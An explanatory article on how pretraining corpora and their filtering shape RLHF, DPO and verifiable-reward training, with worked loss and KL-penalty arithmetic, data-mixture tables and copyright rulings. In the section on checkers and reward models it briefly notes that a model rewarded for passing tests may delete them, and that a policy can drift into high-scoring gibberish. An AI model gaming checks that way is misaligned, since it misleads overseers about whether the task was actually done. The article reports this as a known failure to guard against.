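# Pretraining on web, forum, news and book text as the starting point for RLHF

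## How pretraining and preference training fit together

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text from web pages, forums, news articles and books. In the later stages, together called post-training, developers train the same model further so that it responds to requests the way people want. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Because RLHF always starts from a pretrained model, what it can achieve depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

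### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able"). Its vocabulary is a fixed list, often of around 50,000 tokens. At each position in a text, the network computes a score for every token on the list, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Large Language Models* that almost any language task can be framed as predicting the next token. After "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model should assign a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

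Training runs the same computation on text whose continuation is already known. Suppose a sentence reads "She put the kettle on the table", and the model is predicting the last word. To keep the example simple, it has only three candidates, with invented probabilities of 0.6 for "stove", 0.3 for "table" and 0.1 for "floor". The cross-entropy loss at this position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which here is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The loss would have been 0.51 if the sentence had ended in "stove" and 2.30 if it had ended in "floor", so the loss is high when the model confidently predicts the wrong word.

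The training program then works out which small change to each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) would reduce the loss, and makes that change. Of the three scores, "stove" goes down in proportion to its probability of 0.6, "floor" goes down in proportion to its 0.1, and "table" goes up in proportion to the 0.7 it lacked. If the scores changed by half those amounts, the probabilities would become 0.46 for "stove", 0.44 for "table" and 0.10 for "floor", and the loss would fall from 1.20 to 0.82. Real training averages the loss over many positions before each step and takes far smaller steps. It also continues from the true word each time, whatever the model guessed. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct next word is already in the text.

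What a model learns from predicting the next word depends on the sentence. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, predicting the last word of a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies teaches it that these are flowers, "The square root of 4 is" teaches it some arithmetic, and "The professor said that he", seen often enough, teaches it to associate professors with men. The same training procedure produces all three lessons and has no way to mark the third as unwanted.

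The pretraining loss also pushes a model towards reproducing the whole spread of things people write, in the proportions in which they write them. Suppose the kettle phrase occurs a thousand times in the training text, followed by "stove" 600 times, "table" 300 times and "floor" 100 times. The average loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the model gives these words probabilities of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that put 0.9 on "stove" and 0.05 on each of the others would have an average loss of 1.26. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes why matching these proportions is awkward for an assistant. We would like a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, we would like a coding assistant to recognise common mistakes but still write code like the rare good programmer.

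### What a base model does with a question

A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Given a plain question, it may answer, or it may write something else that would look natural on a web page.

The standard illustrations come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. When asked what a list in a short piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, A to D, and no answer. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) repeats two other examples from the same early work. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model responded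 with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. When told to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote "The small dog crossed the road."

These outputs are reasonable as predictions. A question about code often appears on an exam sheet with four options below it, and a writing assignment often appears in a list of writing assignments. But web text also contains many questions followed by their answers, for example in FAQ lists, so the same model will sometimes answer the question instead. GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time.

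Ouyang and colleagues chose those prompts to illustrate a point, though they did not select among the outputs, and they gave GPT-3 no hint of what sort of document it was in. Such a hint helps a good deal. Two of the researchers competed to find the best introductory text to put before a user's request, spending an hour each. The company's hired labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of bare GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with introductory examples 71% of the time. Some of the apparent gain from post-training therefore came from specifying which kind of text the model should produce. Newer base models also tend to answer more readily than GPT-3 did, since many developers now end pretraining with a step called midtraining, which uses selected, higher-quality text that often includes questions with worked answers.

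### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the later stage most like pretraining. Developers continue training with the same next-token loss, but on example requests paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the model trained for sixteen passes over a set of some 13,000 prompts. After the first pass, its loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise, a sign that it was memorising, yet people's ratings of its answers kept improving. Next-token loss and human approval are evidently different quantities, even when the model is predicting good answers.

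Demonstrations are limited to what people can write, and judging is easier than writing. A person who could not write a decent sonnet, or explain malaria from memory, can often say which of two attempts is better. No one has found a formula that could replace this judgement, so RLHF uses a reward model to turn such judgements into a number.

To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model and replaced its last layer, which produces token scores, with one that gives a single score for a prompt and answer together. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers then trained the model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, a lead of two points means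 an 88% chance, and equal scores mean an even chance.

These scores imperfectly measure something people disagree about. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with just under 70%. The reward model is also a pretrained language model with a new output, so before training on any human comparisons, it already has whatever it learned from web text about which answers sound competent.

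### Reinforcement learning with a leash

In reinforcement learning, the model that produces answers is called the policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model or, in some recipes, the base model. In each round of training, the policy writes a complete answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, which for InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score covers the whole answer, so it doesn't directly identify which sentence was responsible for it.

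Maximising the reward model's score alone goes wrong because the reward model has only seen fluent answers from the SFT model, and its scores for anything very different are unreliable. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (December 2022) warns that the policy can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model. For each answer the policy writes, they compute the probability that the frozen copy assigns to the same tokens, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the gap between the two models' probabilities. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training then maximises roughly the score minus a constant times the drift. If the starting model would have given an answer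 once in a thousand tries and the policy now gives it once in ten, the penalty is about 4.6 times that constant. Rafailov and colleagues mention that the penalty also helps stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data into the reinforcement learning updates removed most of the loss. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. Reward fell considerably, and scores on two of the reading tests never fully recovered, apparently because staying close to the starting model on customers' prompts does not do enough to preserve what that model had learned elsewhere.

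### DPO, which skips the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF but takes fewer steps. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF uses preference data to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy, while DPO trains the policy directly on the preference data. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't generate new answers during training.

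DPO works because the KL-penalised problem has a known best solution, from which the reward can be worked out given the policy. If a policy is the best response to some reward, an answer's reward is reflected in how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, so the ratio of the two probabilities can serve as the score. For each pair of answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the other, relative to a frozen starting model, and it makes the largest updates for pairs that the current model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. On sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

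The starting model matters at least as much in direct preference optimization (DPO) as in RLHF. DPO measures every change against that model, which normally also generated the answers that people compared. When developers use a public preference dataset and don't have access to the model that generated the answers, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, to bring the starting model closer to the text used in preference training.

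### Why nobody starts from random weights

Reinforcement learning in other fields often starts without any prior training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heating on and off at random and gradually learns that warm rooms don't need it. With only two possible actions, random behaviour is right fairly often, and the thermostat can learn from each success.

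Almost no text sampled from a network with random weights would earn a usable reward. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token sequences. Even if a question had a billion acceptable ten-token answers, the network would produce one only about once in 10^38 attempts. The rest of its output would be noise. A labeller comparing two such samples would have no basis for choosing between them, and a reward model trained on fluent answers would give them meaningless scores.

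Rankings convey too little information to teach an untrained network English in practice, even if a patient labeller could in principle lead it there gradually by favouring the noise that looked slightly more like English. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. InstructGPT's reward model learned from roughly 33,000 prompts. Even if every prompt had come with nine ranked answers, the rankings would have amounted to at most about 76 kilobytes, the size of a plain-text file of 13,000 words. That is too little to teach a network English, chemistry and Python, but it can be enough to indicate which of the things a model already does people would like to see more of.

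OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing 10^15 operations a second), while the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning. The argument is reasonable for knowledge but weaker for behaviour, because the same 2% was enough to turn a model that produced exam sheets into one that answers questions. The 2% figure also dates from 2022, and Lambert reports that developers have rapidly increased post-training compute since then, especially for reinforcement learning.

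### Two open questions

If preference training mostly selects and reshapes what a model learned in pretraining, the pretraining text matters. Ouyang and colleagues list the underlying model and its training data first among the factors that determine a tuned model's behavior, ahead of the fine-tuning data and the method. But they had one family of base models, all trained on similar text, so they could not tell which of InstructGPT's habits came from the web and which from 40 contractors. It therefore remains unclear which abilities, facts and attitudes the pretraining text supplies, and how much of each survives the later stages.

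The other question is how large the starting model should be. In the InstructGPT experiments, labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is strong evidence for tuning, but it doesn't show which size is best to tune, because only the smaller model in this comparison was tuned. Measuring the effect of size requires tuning models of different sizes in the same way. At the end of 2022, when published experiments used models with 10 million to 280 billion parameters, Hugging Face wrote that there was no clear answer as to which model made the best starting point.

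### Human preference and checkable answers

Much of the recent evidence on both questions comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is used for tasks where a program can decide whether an answer is right, so it needs neither labellers nor a reward model. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, lists the usual checks: comparing a calculation's result with the known answer, running the test suite on a piece of code, and confirming that the model called the right software tool with the right arguments.

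Training with a checker follows the same loop as RLHF: the policy writes answers, the checker or reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Since both methods train on the policy's own attempts, both depend on what the starting model can produce. This matters more with a checker, because if every attempt at a problem is wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. A reward model can still rank the least bad attempt above the others.

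Scores from checkers and reward models also go wrong in different ways. A checker measures exactly what it tests and nothing else, so a model rewarded for passing tests may delete them. A reward model picks up its labellers' tastes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and went through the possible factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to favour answers that admit uncertainty. Findings about mathematics under RLVR are therefore good evidence on whether reinforcement learning can reach answers that the base model seldom gives, but much weaker evidence on tone, opinions or tact, for which no checker exists.

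Developers combine these methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, put more emphasis on reinforcement learning, training at length on checkable problems and using preference rewards only in the last stage. According to Lambert, by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models in different subjects (nine for Kimi K3) and then teaching a single final model to imitate them all. Comparing a recent base model with its released version therefore measures the combined effect of all these steps, and preference training may account for only a small part of the difference.

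## What the training text contains, source by source

When a developer publishes its pretraining text, researchers can search it for the explanations, dialogues, facts and prejudices that a base model might bring to RLHF. The makers of proprietary models usually share only basic information, such as a cutoff date, a token count or the main sources, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. The best descriptions of the text behind RLHF models therefore come from papers published from 2020 to 2022 and from open projects since then. Even a fully published corpus shows only what a model could have learned, so researchers have to change the text and train again to find out what it did learn from a source.

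### How developers clean a web crawl

Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. Much of the material, such as navigation menus, spam and duplicated press releases, is useless for training. To train GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cut 41 monthly crawls from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, as they report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Later pipelines also discard most of what they start with. The one behind *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) removed 90.5% of documents, leaving 23.6 billion.

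One early step is to guess each page's language. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a pipeline that drops a page if the classifier gives its language label a probability below 0.5. The next step is to find near-duplicates. A standard method, MinHash, treats each document as a set of short sequences and estimates what fraction of all the sequences in two documents appears in both. If two pages share 90 sequences and each has 10 of its own, the fraction is 90/110, or 0.82. HPLT's threshold is 0.8, so it would keep only one of those pages.

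The next rules cover surface features of the text. DeepMind wrote an influential set in 2021 for its model Gopher, and *FLUX* (2026) still applies it. A page fails if it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, if its words average under 3 or over 10 characters, if more than 30% of its lines end in an ellipsis, or if it contains fewer than two "stop words" such as "the". *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that a page without any stop words is probably boilerplate, gibberish or text in another language, though their presence doesn't show that the writing is good.

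Rules designed for ordinary prose can remove mathematics and code, so newer pipelines make exceptions. *Essential-Web* lets pages that look like mathematics or code skip some of the tests, including one that rejects a page with more than ten words from a list of obscenities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting pages into mathematics, code, STEM, English and non-English before searching for suitable filters for each group. None of the Gopher rules checks whether a page is true.

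The last step is usually a trained classifier that scores quality, and what counts as quality has changed. For GPT-3, it meant similarity to reference collections that OpenAI already considered good. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters now in wide use. The FineWeb-Edu filter imitates a larger language model's ratings of how educational a page is. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The filter for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the DCLM approach. According to the study notes *OLMo 3 Pretraining*, the filter's examples of good text include two collections of chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

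The raw web is therefore unrepresentative of the text a recent base model learns from. Some developers now select web pages that resemble an assistant's answers, long before any preference training. Along with midtraining, this may help explain why newer base models answer questions so readily, although the filters' designers tested them on benchmarks and not for this effect.

### Pages that Reddit users linked to

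OpenAI used human votes instead of a classifier to select the pages in WebText, the training text of GPT-2. WebText consists of web pages linked from Reddit posts that received at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of votes for and against. It contains the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them, and the selection reflects Reddit users' interests and their judgement of what deserved reading. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes a second version, WebText2, which added links from January to October 2018 and reached 20.3 million documents and about 16 billion words.

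### Forums, news and books

Question-and-answer sites come closest to an assistant's work. On Stack Exchange, one person describes a problem, others answer, and readers vote on the answers. Stack Exchange supplied 5.7% of the Megatron-Turing model's training text, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). General discussion forums, chat logs and film scripts show people taking turns, misunderstanding each other, joking and losing their tempers.

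News text contains facts tied to dates and short reports that put the main point first. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reported that CC-News, a standard collection that Common Crawl gathers from news sites, contained 150 million articles averaging 418 words.

Books are much longer, and developers have had more trouble getting them. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) reports that the early BookCorpus held about 11,000 titles from Smashwords, a site for self-published books. Books3 had around 200,000. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) notes that these books came from pirate sources and that most were less than 20 years old, so still in copyright. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection, justified including Books3 by the value of books for coherent storytelling and for research on long contexts. *A Survey of Large Language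 Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI has never released the two book collections it used for GPT-3.

Books in DeepMind's collection average 140,000 tokens, compared with about 600 for articles in its news collection. In principle, a model can learn from books how an argument or a plot develops over hundreds of pages, but early models could not take full advantage of this. Gopher's context window, the amount of text it could take into account at once, was 2,048 tokens, about a seventieth of an average book.

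### The mixtures behind the first RLHF models

The table below shows the historical share of training that each kind of text received in the base models from which OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic built their first RLHF systems. The GPT-3 figures come from Brown and colleagues, the Gopher figures from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Chinchilla figures from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and the figures for Anthropic's models from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind trained both Gopher and Chinchilla on a collection it called MassiveText.

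| Kind of text | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla | Anthropic 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 60% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | – | – | in "other" |
| Books | 16% | 27% | 30% | 32% |
| News | – | 10% | 10% | – |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 2% | 1% | in "other" |
| Code | – | 3% | 4% | 10% |
| Other | – | – | – | 3% |
| Tokens in training | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 400 billion |

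A dash means the developer did not list that kind of text separately. GPT-3's column adds up to more than 100% because of rounding. Anthropic's "other" category covers Wikipedia, an open imitation of WebText, Stack Exchange, academic papers, legal documents, patents, film scripts and logs of a technical chat channel.

Developers choose these shares, which often differ greatly from each source's share of the available text. WebText2 made up 4% of the tokens OpenAI had collected but 22% of GPT-3's training, so training covered it about three times. Training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. Brown and colleagues accepted some memorisation in exchange for training more on text they considered better. DeepMind set its proportions by testing which ones gave the best benchmark results. News was its largest collection, at 676 billion tokens, but made up only 10% of the training.

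*Scaling Language Models* suggests that the large share of books in Gopher's training data may explain why its biggest improvements over earlier models were in predicting books and articles. That is plausible, but Gopher also differed from those models in size and in the rest of its data.

For OpenAI's later models there are only indirect estimates. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by merging the most frequent combinations of characters first, so the order of the merges reflects the kinds of text it was trained on. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate that GPT-3.5's tokenizer was trained on 63% code, 27% web text and 7% books. The model itself may have been trained on a different mix.

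### A documented corpus from 2025

Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, is public. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports its size as about 6 trillion tokens, twenty times what GPT-3 trained on. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% and academic PDFs 13.6%. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the corpus, lists the remainder as code (6.9%), mathematical web pages (2.6%), arXiv papers (0.9%) and Wikipedia (0.04%). *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a smaller mixture that is also about 80% web text.

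Dolma 3 Mix has no separate portion for books, news or forums. The Olmo team's policy was to include a source in pretraining only if it could supply enough tokens to make a difference, and to keep small but valuable sources for midtraining. Modern books would have met that standard, since DeepMind's book collection held 560 billion tokens. They were more likely left out because of copyright, as the project gives its training text away.

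### News and forums inside the web

Dolma 3 Mix still includes news and forum pages, because they are web pages. Wettig and colleagues worked out how much of a typical crawl these pages make up. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, had the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model label a sample of pages, and trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. They then ran the classifier on 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had been cleaned with rules and deduplicated. The table gives some of the shares in percent, before and after the two quality filters.

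| Format | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedia-style article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Interview or other transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
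| Fiction, poems and lyrics | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

News articles and the two kinds of forum add up to 18% of the cleaned crawl. If Olmo 3's web text resembles any of these three columns, it contains between 175 and 400 billion tokens of news and between 200 and 560 billion tokens of comments and discussion, compared with 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's entire training run.

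The choice of filter affects which kinds of writing a model learns from. FineWeb-Edu favours encyclopedia-style text and halves the share of comment sections. The DCLM filter keeps more conversation, more fiction and three times the share of question-and-answer pages, which fits the fact that it gives higher scores to text that looks like a chat with GPT-4. Both filters cut news and shop pages.

These shares are estimates. The small classifier agreed with the large model on 92% of the pages where the large model was confident, but on only about 80% in the worst category. The labelling models also could not reliably distinguish comment sections from discussion forums, so Wettig and colleagues merged the two categories.

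Wettig and colleagues also tested which formats help a model, using base models of about a billion parameters. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, the mixture predicted to work best had six times the usual share of academic writing and three times the share of question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it had nearly six times the usual share of tutorials. A mixture tuned to both raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%, and adding the FineWeb-Edu filter raised it to 56.2%. They conclude that "data quality" depends on the task. None of the nine tests measures tact, honesty or tone, so the best mixture for these tests may not be the best start for an assistant.

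### Forum votes as preference data

Votes on forums are human preferences, and Anthropic's researchers used them as such. Askell and colleagues inserted an extra stage, preference model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and the training of a reward model (which they call a preference model) on labellers' comparisons. They built pairs of better and worse texts from three public sources:

- **Stack Exchange** supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question. An answer's score was the logarithm to base 2 of one plus its upvotes, rounded, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted it. An answer with seven upvotes scores 3, and an accepted answer with one upvote scores 2.
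- **Reddit** supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment, where the one with more upvotes counted as better. The researchers restricted this to forums they thought good, such as "AskHistorians" and "changemyview".
- **Wikipedia** supplied 1.4 million pairs from edits that undid suspected vandalism. The restored text counted as better.

The extra stage helped most when labelled comparisons were scarce. When trained afterwards on only 500 pairs, preference models above roughly a billion parameters became clearly more accurate at picking the better text, while smaller ones did not benefit. The tests covered summaries, everyday common sense and ethical judgements, which have little in common with programming questions or vandalised encyclopedia pages, so the larger models seem to have learned something general about good and bad text.

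Training worked better when the researchers discarded the forums' rankings and taught the model only to label one text in each pair good and the other bad, which suggests that the exact order of merit was not what helped. The change gained about 5 percentage points with 500 labelled pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn one community's order before it can learn another's. Training on votes alone transferred badly, perhaps because the model picked up superficial cues such as length. It worked once the researchers added ordinary next-token prediction on the better text.

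These experiments measured only how well the models judged text. Askell and colleagues expected a better judge to produce a better policy in reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy in this paper.

### Copyright and licensing

In June 2025 a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence, but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. The judge also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, scanning them and destroying them. Emmons (2026), in *Federal judge rules it's 'fair use' for Anthropic to destroy rare books*, quotes the order: "The print original was destroyed. One replaced the other." A $1.5 billion settlement in the case won approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked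 Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The *Bartz* ruling doesn't settle the matter for other developers, because it and the June 2025 decision in *Kadrey v. Meta* are limited to the facts before each court, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against the AI developer Ross Intelligence over its use of the summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon. In New York, the judge had not yet decided the fair-use question in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI by the autumn.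 A Copyright Alliance brief (2026) supporting the plaintiffs in those lawsuits argues that a robust market in licences for training text already exists and that unlicensed training harms it. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October. The rulings so far concern books and legal summaries, and do not settle how the law treats forum posts, whose copyright generally belongs to the many people who wrote them.

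## What theory says preference training can draw from a base model

Inspecting the training text shows what a model could have learned. The amount that preference training can bring out depends on how often the base model already writes good answers. Theorists have worked out this relationship in some detail, starting from the KL-penalised objective that RLHF and DPO share.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

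For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, π(y) the probability that the policy writes it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

average r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The average runs over the answers the policy writes, and β sets the price of drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises this quantity is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

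where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 0.2. Since exp(1/0.2) is about 148, ideal training multiplies the odds of a good answer by 148. A model that starts by giving good answers 1% of the time ends up giving them about 60% of the time. If it starts at 0.01%, it ends up at about 1.5%. If the model has zero probability of giving a good answer at the start, training leaves that probability at zero, however large the reward.

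The optimum is 60% because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the average reward. Going from 60% to 99% would add 0.39 to the average reward but 0.48 to the penalty, which would rise from 0.42 to 0.90.

A developer can weaken the penalty on drift from the base model by lowering β. With β at 0.1, the odds of a good answer grow about 22,000-fold, and the model that started with 0.01% good answers reaches 69%. But a weaker penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reward. Suppose that good answers start at 1% and that the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 1.2 to a flawed answer that starts at 0.01%. The flawed answer ends up at 1.6% with β at 0.2, and at 35% with β at 0.05.

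The formula also predicts that a pattern learned from web text will survive preference training unless it affects the reward, because two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. If a base model's good answers call an unnamed nurse "she" nine times out of ten, and the reward model scores both pronouns equally, the ideal tuned model's good answers will do the same.

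### Preference training as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief given evidence. The starting model is the prior belief, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the tuned model is the revised belief. They show that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the policy and π*, so training has a fixed target distribution to approximate.

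Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy explored perfectly. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

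In the Bayesian reading, preference training can fail because the developer chooses the wrong target, or because the developer chooses the right one and doesn't reach it. Reinforcement learning is also only one way to reach the target in this reading. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged, discard unacceptable answers and sample again.

All this describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the result still holds when developers use no explicit penalty and instead stop training once the policy has drifted a certain distance, and treats it as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues also mention that in Anthropic's 2022 RLHF experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, which they could not explain.

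### Finding good answers by sampling

A policy also has to produce good answers before training can reinforce them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 100 samples, a model that gives good answers 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one, while a model that gives them 0.01% of the time has a 1% chance. The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, so in practice an answer with "zero" probability is one too rare to appear in the samples a developer can draw.

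Best-of-N sampling uses the same arithmetic without further training. The model writes N answers, a reward model or checker scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the scorer is always right, the method succeeds whenever at least one answer is good, and researchers call its success rate pass@N. Some theorists study best-of-N sampling instead of reinforcement learning because it is much easier to analyse. They cite experiments in which best-of-N results were a good guide to a model's performance after reinforcement learning.

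### The coverage principle

Developers usually track pretraining by its cross-entropy loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that coverage is more informative about what comes after. Their measure, the coverage profile, compares a model with a source of answers, such as the process that produced the training text. For a number N,

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

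Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the source, π is the source's probability for that answer, and π̂ is the model's. The profile measures failures, so lower values are better. Suppose the source gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model gives them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005. The model produces C 40 times less often than the source does, and A and B slightly more often. Because 40 is above 10 but below 100, Cov_10 is 0.2, which is C's share of the source's answers, and Cov_100 is zero.

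In best-of-N sampling, the ratio determines how many attempts the model needs to match one draw from the source. If an answer is 40 times rarer under the model than under the source, the model needs about 40 times as many tries to produce it. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, with N proportional to the number of samples.

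The source must contain good answers. If only 10% of its answers to a prompt are correct, a model needs ten times as many attempts to get the same result as it would if all of them were correct, and the bound on its failure rate is ten times looser. A base model gets its coverage from its training text, so even faithful imitation cannot give it a kind of answer that nobody wrote and that it cannot work out.

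#### Why next-token training improves coverage

Next-token training improves the coverage profile without computing it, because the loss is logarithmic. If a model gives a training example 1/N of the probability that the source gives it, the model's loss on that example is log N higher than that of a model that matches the source. A model that did this often would fit the training text noticeably worse than the alternatives, so training would not produce it.

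A model can have good coverage even when its loss is very high. Suppose an outcome occurs once in a thousand cases and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the outcome never appears in the training set, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss on new cases is then infinite, even though it covers 99.9% of them.

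The loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. An estimate of the number of samples needed, if based on this loss alone, would therefore grow exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The KL divergence between source and model grew in proportion to the length of the path, but the coverage profile at the end of training did not change.

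Their main theorem assumes that the model can match the source exactly, that training finds the best fit to the data, and that prompts have the same distribution in pretraining and post-training. Ordinary gradient descent does less well because, in the simplified models they analyse, its coverage can worsen with length. Limiting the size of each update removes this problem.

#### Why a lower loss can mean worse coverage

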